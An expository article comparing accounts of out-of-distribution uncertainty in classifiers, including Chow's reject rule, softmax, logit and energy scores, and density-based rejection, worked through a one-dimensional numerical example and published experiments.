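# How pattern recognition interprets out-of-distribution uncertainty: the standard views compared

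## What a classifier learns and how an input can fall outside it

Pattern recognition studies how machines assign observations to categories, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam". A classifier is a program that makes these assignments, and most classifiers learn their rule from labelled examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a new input comes from the same source as those examples. The input is in-distribution (ID) if it does and OOD if it doesn't.

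An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes, so a food classifier given a selfie still returns a dish. Researchers have proposed at least seven accounts of what it would mean for the classifier to detect that something is wrong, and these accounts disagree about some inputs.

### From labelled pairs to class probabilities

Training starts from pairs (x, y). Here x is the observed input, for instance the pixel values of a photograph, and y is its label. The usual assumption is that the pairs are independent draws from one joint distribution p(x, y). Zhang, Liu and Suen (2020), in *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition*, describe the purpose of pattern recognition as learning either this joint distribution or the conditional distribution p(y|x). The two differ by one factor:

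p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The density p(x) describes how often inputs near x occur, whatever their class. The conditional distribution p(y|x) describes how inputs with the value x divide among the classes. An ordinary neural classifier learns p(y|x) but not p(x).

It does so in three steps. Layers of computation turn x into a list of numbers, the features, in the last hidden layer. From the features the network computes one score z for each class, the logit. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

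p(k|x) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 have exponentials of about 6, 3 and 1, so the three classes receive probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.105, while 0.1 gives 2.303. The loss has no term for inputs outside the training set.

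Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one, but it also discards information about whether the evidence is weak for all the classes. Subtracting 10 from each of the three logits above shrinks every exponential by the same factor, so the probabilities remain 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Bayes' rule shows why any classifier, not just a neural network, can give a confident answer for an input unlike its training data. For known classes, p(y|x) = p(x|y)p(y)/p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x|y)p(y) over those classes. Suppose two classes are equally common and their densities at some x are 0.2 and 0.05. The class probabilities are then 80% and 20%. If both densities were a hundred thousand times smaller at another x, the probabilities would still be 80% and 20%. Even a perfect classifier behaves this way, because p(y|x) is calculated on the assumption that one of the known classes is correct.

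The closed-world assumption, as Zhang and colleagues state it, is that the label of every training and test input belongs to a fixed set of classes {1, …, k}. Softmax accordingly divides the whole input space into k regions, and *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) notes that this leaves no "none of the above" option. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

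Normalisation is a design choice, however. For a five-class classifier of plant disease, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) replaces the softmax with five independent yes-or-no outputs, one for each class, so all five can be low at once. They may not be low for a meaningless input, though, because the training set still contains only members of the five classes.

Some authors, including Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use "closed-world assumption" more broadly to mean that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Zhang and colleagues treat that as a separate assumption. A familiar class in an unfamiliar form, such as a cartoon cat, violates the assumption of a common distribution even though it belongs to the fixed list of classes.

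### Kinds of departure from the training data

Semantic shift means that the input belongs to a class absent from training, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a photograph of an aeroplane. Covariate shift means that the input belongs to a known class but looks different from the training examples, such as a cartoon cat or a scan from another hospital's machine. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish the two by whether the shift preserves the label. Covariate shift does, so a good classifier might still answer correctly, whereas under semantic shift every available answer is wrong. Researchers further divide semantic shift into near OOD, where the input closely resembles the training data, and far OOD, where it hardly does.

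Yang and colleagues write semantic shift as P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), meaning that the label distribution differs between training and test. The inequality also holds when only the proportions of the labels change, such as when users send a larger share of cat pictures than the training set had. Yang and colleagues exclude this case by also requiring that OOD inputs share no label with the training data.

Older statistical work drew the boundaries elsewhere. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that some contradicted others. They proposed "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions of training and test, and distinguished three main forms:

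- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. They confine the term to problems where the input determines the class, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud.
- Prior probability shift: the class proportions p(y) change and p(x|y) stays the same. This applies where the class produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms.
- Concept shift: the relation between input and class changes while the input distribution p(x), or in the disease type of problem the class proportions p(y), stays the same.

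The cartoon cat is an awkward case under this scheme. If the class "cat" produces the picture, the change is in p(x|y), and the strict name for it is concept shift. Researchers in OOD detection nevertheless call it covariate shift, and this looser usage has prevailed.

An input can be rare without any shift in the distribution. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* with a distribution of cats. A dog would be an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed, would be an outlier because it is improbable but comes from the same distribution as the other cats. A new breed would be a novelty because the distribution of cats has itself changed. Ruff and colleagues then drop the distinction because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. It still matters to the user of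 a cat-and-dog classifier, which has a correct label for a LaPerm but not for an aeroplane.

"Out-of-distribution" therefore covers several things. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal argue that the standard definition, a difference in distribution, is ambiguous, and they distinguish four types of OOD data. Researchers also disagree about which departures from the training distribution a system should flag.

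### A numerical example

One dimension is enough to keep these possibilities apart. Let class A be a normal distribution with mean −2 and class B a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1 and both equally common. (Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with a similar pair, centred at −2 and 2 in training and at −1 and 1 in the test data.) The density of the training inputs is

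p(x) = ½φ(x + 2) + ½φ(x − 2)

where φ is the standard normal density, φ(t) = exp(−t²/2)/√(2π). The density of B divided by the density of A is exp(4x), so Bayes' rule gives

p(B|x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−4x)]

and p(A|x) is the remainder. At x = 1, for instance, B has a probability of 98.2%. A softmax over two classes with logits 0 and 4x is exactly this function. The example thus contains no estimation error, and where two accounts disagree about an input, poor training cannot be the reason.

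Three test inputs serve for the comparison.

| Input | Position | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | Midway between the classes, two standard deviations from each mean | Nothing requires a foreign source: about 6% of ordinary inputs fall within half a unit of 0 |
| x = 10 | Eight standard deviations above the mean of B, twelve above the mean of A | Either a B with a changed appearance (covariate shift) or something new (semantic shift) |
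| x = 2 | Exactly at the mean of B | A new class C, whose distribution in x coincides with that of B (semantic shift) |

We cannot tell from the value 10 alone which of its two origins is the true one. Class C is like a counterfeit coin of the right weight in a sorter that measures only weight. If class C takes over half of B's share of the inputs, p(x) stays the same, which is an exception to Yang and colleagues' remark that a shift in the labels naturally triggers a shift in p(x).

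By contrast, a B with a value above 5 would be a rare but legitimate input in this example. About one B in 740 has such a value even when the source has not changed.

### Scores, thresholds and measures of success

A detector computes a number for each input, called a score, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Here, a higher score means a more suspicious input, though many papers use the opposite sign. Hendrycks and Gimpel, for example, used the largest softmax probability, so a low value marked an input as suspicious. Depending on the application, the system might respond to a flag by alerting a person or by withholding its label at a stated penalty, which is known as the reject option.

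Hendrycks and Gimpel separated two tasks for such a score, predicting whether the classifier's label is wrong and predicting whether the input comes from a different distribution. If the classifier misreads a smudged but genuine digit, flagging that digit is a success for an error detector but a false alarm for an OOD detector.

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. Suppose four ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and three OOD inputs score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, where higher scores are more suspicious. These form twelve ID-OOD pairs. The OOD input at 0.3 outranks two ID inputs, the one at 0.6 outranks three, and the one at 0.9 outranks all four. The OOD input therefore ranks higher in nine of the twelve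 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. An uninformative score gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the probabilities are misleading. In the experiment with random noise, the average predicted probability for noise was 91%, yet the AUROC was 0.90 because most real digits received an even higher probability.

FPR@95 is the fraction of OOD inputs that a detector accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs (*In or Out?*, 2023). For example, if that threshold accepts nineteen of twenty ID inputs and three of ten OOD inputs, FPR@95 is 30%. A lower value is better. An accepted OOD input is called a false positive because ID is, by convention, the positive class. The measure appears in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and was still in use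 in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

A detector can do well on AUROC and badly on FPR@95. Suppose it scores twenty ID inputs and ten OOD inputs. Two of the ID inputs are rare specimens with the highest scores of all, and the ten OOD inputs all score above the other eighteen. The AUROC is 18/20, or 0.90. But to accept nineteen of the ID inputs (95%), the threshold must be above the score of one of the rare specimens, so the detector also accepts all ten OOD inputs and FPR@95 is 100%.

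Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of a detector's flags that are correct does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and FPR@95 is 30%. The detector flags 70 of the 100 OOD inputs and 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which is 495, so only about one flag in eight is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, partly because AUROC is not ideal when base rates differ greatly. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, observe that researchers have proposed many detectors but said comparatively little about how to evaluate them.

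### Five names for related tasks

Different research communities studied the problem of unfamiliar inputs under different names. Formal definitions of "discordant observations" go back to the 19th century, according to Ruff and colleagues. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, quote a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that appears to deviate markedly from the other members of its sample, but they note that it leaves open how to measure the deviation and how much of it is "marked". Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017, shortly after Hendrycks and Gimpel set out the task and its first standard tests.

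The communities borrowed little from one another. Salehi and colleagues cite the practice of training with a set of outside examples. It appeared as "outlier exposure", as "background modeling" and, in much the same form, as semi-supervised anomaly detection, and each field treated it as a new idea.

Yang and colleagues sort the tasks by four criteria: which kind of shift the system must detect, whether the ID data form one class or several, whether the system must also classify the ID inputs, and whether it receives all observations at once or trains before receiving new inputs. Novelty detection can involve one class or several, so the table omits that criterion.

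| Task | Shift to detect | Classifies ID inputs as well? | Data available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Covariate ("sensory") or semantic | No | Training data, then new inputs |
| Novelty detection | Semantic | No | Training data, then new inputs |
| Open-set recognition | Semantic | Yes | Training data, then new inputs |
| OOD detection | Mainly semantic | Usually | Training data, then new inputs |
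| Outlier detection | Either | No | All observations at once |

Anomaly detection is used to find faults or fraud, whereas novelty detection is used to find unfamiliar inputs for further learning. Salehi and colleagues define some of these terms differently. They treat novelty detection as open-set recognition with a single known class, and their definition of anomaly detection allows for a few anomalies in the training data.

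Open-set recognition and OOD detection differ mainly in how researchers test them. An open-set test splits one dataset by class, for example using six handwritten digits for training and the other four as unknowns. A typical OOD test uses two datasets, such as the small photographs of CIFAR-10 as ID and the house numbers of SVHN as OOD. Yang and colleagues conclude that both tasks address semantic shift.

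The boundary between open-set recognition and OOD detection has since largely disappeared. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, surveyed work with models that link images to text, chiefly CLIP, and found no separate open-set papers at the leading venues by June 2024. OOD detection had absorbed the open-set tests. The definition of OOD had also changed, so that with CLIP an input is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user names, regardless of what was in the model's training data.

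### Seven questions

None of these task names fixes what the score should measure. Li and colleagues argue that the popular scores measure either doubt about the label or distance between features, and that neither amounts to an answer about whether the input comes from a different distribution. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, reject low density as the criterion and defend a likelihood ratio, the density of the input under one source divided by its density under another. Behind the competing scores lie seven different questions about an input x:

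1. Is there doubt about which of the known classes is correct for x?
2. Is x improbable under the distribution of the training data?
3. Is x far from the training examples, measured in the features that the classifier has learned?
4. Does x belong to a class that was absent from training?
5. Do the training data leave open which model is right, in a way that affects the prediction for x (epistemic uncertainty)?
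6. Is x more probable under a stated alternative source than under the training source?
7. Is x so extreme that inputs from the training source would reach the same level less often than a chosen false-alarm rate allows?

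## Doubt between the known classes

The first account treats doubt about the label as the warning sign. It goes back to machines for reading printed characters, where worn type and electrical noise could make one character look like another. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treats reading a character as a statistical decision. The designer assigns a loss to every possible outcome, including a refusal to name the character, and looks for the system with the lowest expected loss. The paper takes the character style and the statistics of the noise as given, so every mark is one of the known characters and the only uncertainty is which one.

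### Chow's reject rule

The rule follows from comparing two costs. Suppose a correct label costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs t. Let m(x) be the largest of the class probabilities p(k|x), which statisticians call posterior probabilities because they apply after one has seen the input. There are then two sensible actions for an input x:

- Assign the most probable class. This is wrong with probability 1 − m(x), so the expected cost is 1 − m(x).
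- Reject the input, at a cost of t.

Rejection is cheaper when t < 1 − m(x), so the rule is

reject x if m(x) < 1 − t

Choosing the action with the lower expected loss for each input also minimises the average loss over all inputs. The value t is the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. If a misrouted letter costs £5 and a clerk can read the address for £1, t is 0.2 and the machine should reject any address whose most probable reading has a probability below 80%. With K classes, the largest probability is never below 1/K, so the rule never rejects an input if t is at least 1 − 1/K, which is one half for two classes.

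Chow returned to the rule in 1970. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, explains that the rule is optimal in the sense that no other rule rejects fewer inputs at the same error rate. For example, if another rule accepts an input with a 30% chance of error and rejects one with a 5% chance, swapping the two decisions lowers the expected number of errors without changing the number of rejections.

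The error rate e(t) and the rejection rate r(t) obey a relation that Chow derived:

e(t) = ∫₀ᵗ r(s) ds − t · r(t)

If t rises slightly, the rule begins to accept inputs whose chance of error is almost exactly t, so each newly accepted input adds about t to the expected number of errors. With correct posteriors, an engineer could calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone, without labels for the test inputs. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) gives an upper bound on the rejection rate: the error rate without rejection, divided by t. The bound holds because every rejected input has a chance of error above t.

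In the numerical example the log-odds for B are 4x. With t = 0.2, the rule rejects inputs whose largest class probability is below 0.8, which means odds below 4 to 1. These are the inputs with |4x| < ln 4 = 1.386, or |x| below about 0.35. They make up 4.0% of ID inputs, well within Hellman and Raviv's bound of 11.4%. Rejecting them reduces errors from 2.3% of all inputs to 0.9%, and the average loss from 0.023 to 0.017. About two thirds of the rejected inputs would have received the right label, but the rule still lowers the average loss because the loss for an error is five times that for a rejection.

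### Estimated probabilities

These results require exact posteriors, but a trained classifier only has estimates. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule is then no longer optimal. They assumed that estimates are accurate where the classes are well separated and poor where they overlap, which is where the decision to reject matters.

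Suppose the trained classifier in the numerical example returns log-odds of 4x + 1 instead of 4x. With t = 0.2, the rule then rejects inputs between −0.60 and 0.10, whereas the correct interval runs from −0.35 to 0.35. A different threshold would change the interval's width but leave its centre at −0.25, so no single threshold gives the correct interval. With separate thresholds on the estimated probability, 0.92 for accepting B and 0.60 for accepting A, the classifier rejects the same inputs that Chow's rule would reject with the true posteriors.

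Fumera and colleagues proposed a separate rejection threshold for each class. They proved that, at any rejection rate, some set of these thresholds gives an accuracy at least as high as Chow's single threshold, since the class thresholds can all be set equal. They also tested whether accuracy improved in practice, using 10,944 pixels of aerial and radar imagery of farmland near Feltwell in England. Each pixel had to be assigned to one of five classes, such as potatoes or bare soil. Class-specific thresholds gave higher accuracy on the accepted pixels for both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network, over rejection rates up to 20%. But Fumera and colleagues set the thresholds on the same test data that they used for the comparison. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns in the test set better than one, so the true gain may be smaller.

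### Inputs outside the list of classes

Better estimates would not help with the other two inputs of the numerical example, because there the posteriors are already exact.

| Input | Log-odds for B | Largest class probability | Chow's rule at t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Reject |
| x = 2 | 8 | 0.9997 | Accept as B |
| x = 10 | 40 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Accept as B |

The rule rejects x = 0, which may well be an ordinary input, and accepts x = 10 with near certainty. Changing t does not help, because the largest probability rises steadily with distance from 0. Any threshold strict enough to reject x = 10 also rejects every input between −10 and 10, which is practically all of the training distribution. If all the OOD inputs were at 10 or beyond, this score would have an AUROC of almost exactly 0, far worse than chance.

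The cause is that Chow's rule assumes every input belongs to a known class. Let q(x) be the probability that x does. The most probable known class is then correct with probability m(x)q(x), and the expected cost of assigning it is 1 − m(x)q(x). Chow's rule sets q(x) to 1. If a new class C has taken half of B's share, q(2) is about one half and the label "B" at x = 2 has an expected cost of about 0.5. Rejecting costs 0.2, so it is the right decision by Chow's own standard. At x = 10, m(x) is practically 1, so the decision depends on q(10). If the input is a B with a changed appearance, acceptance is right. The class probabilities contain no information about q, since they presuppose a known class.

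Dalitz reports that by 1993 Dubuisson and Masson had called Chow's rejection an "ambiguity reject" and added a separate "distance reject" for inputs far from all the training examples. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) make the same division in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, using the names ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. They trace ambiguity to two causes that more training data would not remove. The features may not determine the class, as at x = 0, or the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true boundary, as when the boundary is curved and the model is linear.

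Dalitz, for example, worked on character recognition in old prints, including a Greek chant book from 1847, in which a worn symbol can break into fragments. A classifier that receives one fragment assigns probabilities that sum to one across the complete symbols, although the fragment is none of them. Dalitz concludes that a threshold on class probabilities may catch some unknown inputs, but only as "a mere random side effect".

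### Softmax, logits and energy

Deep learning revived the rule for a purpose Chow never considered, the detection of OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel put the largest softmax probability, now usually called MSP, in place of m(x). As a score of suspicion it is

s_MSP(x) = 1 − max_k p(k|x)

They set no penalty for a rejection and measured how well the score ranks inputs over all thresholds. The side effect was large. The AUROC was 0.95 with CIFAR-10 as the ID source and pictures of scenes as the OOD source, and also 0.95 for a classifier of film reviews that received product reviews. Results were weaker where the OOD inputs resembled the training data. A classifier of newsgroup posts that had never seen five of the twenty subjects reached 0.75, and a part-of-speech tagger for newspaper text reached only 0.61 on weblogs. Salehi and colleagues conclude from this work that a model of p(y|x) can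 be useful for OOD detection and that a model of p(x) isn't always necessary.

Entropy, −Σ p(k|x) log p(k|x), is a related score that depends on how the probability spreads over all the classes. For two classes, it ranks inputs exactly as MSP does. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried an equivalent score, the divergence of the softmax probabilities from a uniform distribution, and found that its results correlated highly with those of MSP.

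Both scores depend only on differences between logits. The maximum logit, or MaxLogit, skips the normalisation:

s_MaxLogit(x) = −max_k z_k

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed MaxLogit for classifiers with many classes, where MSP works poorly. An example suggests why. In a classifier with a thousand classes, a photograph of a dog might get a logit of 12 for each of two similar breeds and 0 for everything else, so its largest softmax probability is just under 50%. An unfamiliar object might get a logit of 7 for one class and 0 for the other 999, which gives 52%. MSP therefore ranks the dog as slightly more suspicious, while MaxLogit ranks the two correctly because it compares their largest logits, 12 and 7. In the paper's experiments, MaxLogit did better than MSP on all three measures for both ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in a thousand classes,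 and Places365, a set of scenes.

The energy score uses all the logits. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives the formula in its 2025 version as

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

where T is a "temperature" that controls how much the smaller logits count. A higher energy is more suspicious. With T = 1 the sum is the denominator of the softmax, so the scores are connected by

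log max_k p(k|x) = max_k z_k + E(x)

Subtracting 10 from each of the logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0 raises the energy from −2.3 to 7.7 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), the largest softmax probability was 1.0 for an in-distribution photograph and 0.99 for an out-of-distribution image of a house number, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

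Energy might also indicate whether x is improbable under the training data. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) derives this interpretation by converting energies into a probability density. If exp(z_k) is proportional to the joint density of x and class k, then summing over the classes makes exp(−E(x)) proportional to p(x), so the energy equals −log p(x) plus a constant.

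Ordinary training does not guarantee the condition in that derivation. Cross-entropy depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same function of x to every logit leaves the loss unchanged but can change the energy by any amount. Both classifiers in the following table have the same class probabilities as the numerical example.

| Logits for A and B | E(0) | E(2) | E(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
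| −2x and 2x | −0.7 | −4.0 | −20.0 |
| log[½φ(x + 2)] and log[½φ(x − 2)] | 2.9 | 1.6 | 33.6 |

The input x = 10 is the least suspicious of the three with the first pair of logits, but by far the most suspicious with the second, because those logits are logarithms of densities. The two classifiers have the same training loss, so when the energy score succeeds with an ordinary network, it does so because of the architecture and the course of the optimisation. Neither classifier flags x = 2, where a member of the new class C has the same logits as a member of B.

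### Confidence far from the training data

The first row of the table is typical of a large family of networks. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks whose units apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. Their theorem covers the usual convolutional and residual networks of this kind. It concerns what happens when someone takes an input x and multiplies it by an ever larger number α:

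1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the ray αx eventually enters one region and stays there.
3. On the rest of the ray every logit changes at a constant rate. Except for special directions in which two classes tie, one class gains on all the others and its lead grows without limit.
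4. The softmax probability of that class therefore tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical linear weights within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network could hardly violate. When it holds, moving far enough in almost any direction brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. Dividing the logits by a temperature only means that the same confidence is reached farther out, because the top logit's lead over the others still grows without limit. A reject option based on the same probabilities also fails.

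In the numerical example, near certainty at x = 10 is the correct posterior for two normal classes. A ReLU network would become nearly certain far from the data even if the correct posterior there were 50:50.

Radial basis function networks behave differently. They add up bumps centred on the training examples, and each bump shrinks towards zero with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to 0, so each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved this, with an explicit distance beyond which it holds. A network with narrow bumps would return about 50% at x = 10, and Chow's rule would reject the input. The 50% is a badly wrong estimate of p(B|x) under the two-class model, but it is a useful warning. The network gives this warning only because it is built so that its output depends on distance from the training examples.

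The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image cannot be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore trained networks to spread their probabilities evenly over the classes on noise images, and on the nearby images where the network was most confident. They report lower confidence on noise and on unrelated image collections, with a similar error rate on the original task.

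### Experiments on label uncertainty

If these scores measure only label uncertainty, as Li and colleagues argue, they should fail on ID inputs with several plausible labels and on OOD inputs that strongly resemble one known class. Li and colleagues tested for both failures.

Many photographs in ImageNet-1K show objects from more than one of its thousand classes, but each has only one recorded label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs, then computed uncertainty scores from several networks. The average uncertainty was much higher than for other ID photographs. The detectors achieved an AUROC of only around 0.6 when separating the multi-label photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes that do not overlap with the original thousand. This subset is harder than ImageNet as a whole, so the figure does not measure ordinary performance. Still, the photographs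 clearly come from the training distribution, and the scores barely separate them from new classes. For Chow's purpose, a high score on such a photograph may be correct, because the recorded label is uncertain.

The opposite failure is easiest to see in a small classifier that Li and colleagues trained to distinguish cars from trucks. It confidently labelled pictures of dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with that on real trucks. Larger networks had similar trouble with photographs of striped patterns, on which all the scores performed at about chance level.

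Li and colleagues then measured FPR@95 for 14 models trained or adapted to classify ImageNet-1K, using three OOD collections: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and photographs of living things from iNaturalist. On average, MSP accepted 66.5% of the OOD images, and MaxLogit, energy and entropy each accepted more than 60%. Stronger models did better but still accepted many. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 83% with ResNet-18, a small network, and 56% with ViT-G/14, a much larger network first trained on internet-scale data.

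A language test gave even worse results. The language model BART was trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of ID pairs. Li and colleagues then gave it pairs from two other sources. For SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, FPR@95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for all four scores. A detector that flags 5% of everything at random would reach 95%, so the scores did no better than chance at this threshold. For QNLI, which derives from questions about Wikipedia, FPR@95 is 82.6% to 88.4% in the paper's table but above 92% in its text.

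The SNLI result is a more serious failing for some uses of the scores than for others. SNLI has the same task and three labels as Multi-NLI, so its pairs are a case of covariate shift, and BART may classify many of them correctly. The scores give no warning to a user who wants to know that the source has changed, but accepting a correctly classified SNLI pair is not a mistake if the aim is to avoid wrong labels.

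### The case for label-uncertainty scores

The best defence of the account rests on this difference in purpose. Chow set out to decide when a label is too risky to use, and the scores do that well for inputs from known classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel used MSP to separate correct from incorrect predictions and obtained an AUROC of 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100. The probabilities were too high, with wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 averaging 80%, but their order was still informative, and a user can set the threshold on labelled examples. Current reject-option methods still use the cost-based model, as in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*.

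The scores have also been hard to beat at OOD detection. Salehi and colleagues described MSP in 2021 as a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass", and Li and colleagues concede that simple methods like it tend to give state-of-the-art results. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, call MaxLogit the simplest and most powerful method. Their method adds information from some of the other large logits to the maximum logit, which reduced FPR@95 on an ImageNet benchmark by 6.73% relative to MaxLogit alone. The scores also appeal because they all work with an existing classifier and need no OOD examples. These benchmark results are compatible with Li and colleagues' criticism, because a score can rank most foreign inputs correctly when they happen to produce smaller or more even logits, and still have no means of recognising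 the rest.

The defence based on Chow's purpose is also weaker for new classes than for covariate shift, because every accepted input from a new class is misclassified. Suppose 5% of inputs belong to new classes and the detector accepts 66.5% of them, the average for MSP in Li and colleagues' tests. The classifier then makes 3.3 extra errors per hundred inputs, and Chow's formula for the error rate leaves them all out.

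## Low probability under the training data

Chow's rule assumes that a known class produced every input, so it accepts x = 10. The second account uses the density p(x), which the class probabilities leave out. On this view, an input is OOD if the training source would rarely produce anything like it.

### Distance rejection

The "distance reject" that Dubuisson and Masson added to Chow's rule in 1993 is a threshold on the mixture density, the sum of the class densities weighted by how common each class is. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, credit them with the first rule of this kind. The idea may be older, since Smyth, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, also cites a 1977 paper by Aitchison, Habbema and Kay for thresholds on the densities of known classes. Despite the name "distance rejection",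 the rule contains no distance. With c for the density threshold and t for Chow's rejection cost, a system that uses both kinds of rejection takes three steps:

1. Reject x as unknown if p(x) < c.
2. Otherwise, reject x as ambiguous if the largest class probability is below 1 − t.
3. Otherwise, assign the most probable class.

The order matters because some inputs are both ambiguous and improbable. If two classes lie side by side in a plane, the strip of ambiguous inputs between them extends indefinitely in both directions, far beyond any training data. With this order, inputs that far out count as unknown.

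Ruff and colleagues set the threshold through α, the share of ordinary inputs that the designer is willing to reject. The accepted region is then the smallest one that holds a share 1 − α of the training distribution. For a standard normal distribution and α = 5%, it runs from −1.96 to 1.96. This approach relies on what they call the concentration assumption, which is that ordinary inputs mostly occupy a small, bounded part of the input space, while anomalies can be anywhere.

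In the numerical example, α = 5% gives a threshold of 0.0516 and an accepted region from −3.64 to 3.64.

| Input | p(x) | Density threshold alone | With Chow's rule at t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.054 | Accept, narrowly | Reject as ambiguous |
| x = 2 | 0.20 | Accept | Accept as B |
| x = 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Reject | Reject as unknown |

The density rule rejects x = 10, which Chow's rule accepted with near certainty. The user learns that the input is unusual, whether it is a changed B or something new. The decision on x = 0 is more sensitive to the choice of α. The density there is just above the threshold, so the rule accepts it at α = 5% but would reject it at 5.4%.

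Density cannot separate members of the new class C from ID inputs. They have the same densities as members of B, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The value 2 is practically the densest point of the training distribution, so any threshold that rejected it would reject nearly everything.

In practice the designer must estimate p(x), so errors in the training set affect which inputs the rule rejects. Suppose 1% of the training inputs are faulty readings that cluster around 10 with a variance of 1. The density at 10 rises from 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.004. The rule still rejects x = 10 at α = 5%, but accepts it at α = 0.1%. Ruff and colleagues note that a larger α makes a detector more robust to contamination but often produces more false alarms. They also point out that estimating a density is an inefficient way to find one boundary, because the density determines the boundaries for every α. One-class classifiers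 avoid some of this inefficiency by learning a single boundary directly.

### Density and the reliability of a classifier

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Bishop argued for checking whether inputs are novel. Industrial users hesitated to adopt neural networks because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of errors. He studied how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output, and demonstrated a measure of novelty on a system that monitored oil flow in multiphase pipelines.

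Density should matter for reliability because the training loss is an average over training inputs, so a mistake at x counts in proportion to p(x). With 10,000 training inputs drawn from the distribution in the numerical example, about 200 fall in an interval of width 0.1 around x = 2 and about 54 in an equally wide interval around x = 0. Around x = 10, the expected number is 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The optimiser can therefore leave the network with any output at x = 10 without noticeably raising the loss. In this argument, low density is a sign that the classifier's answer was not checked during training, whatever the source of the input.

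Smyth's work on NASA's Deep Space Network shows the practical value of such a check. The network tracks planetary spacecraft with large antennas, each of which can develop thousands of rare faults. Smyth combined a neural classifier, which covered the normal state and three common faults, with a density model that used two of the twelve input features. A fifth state covered everything else.

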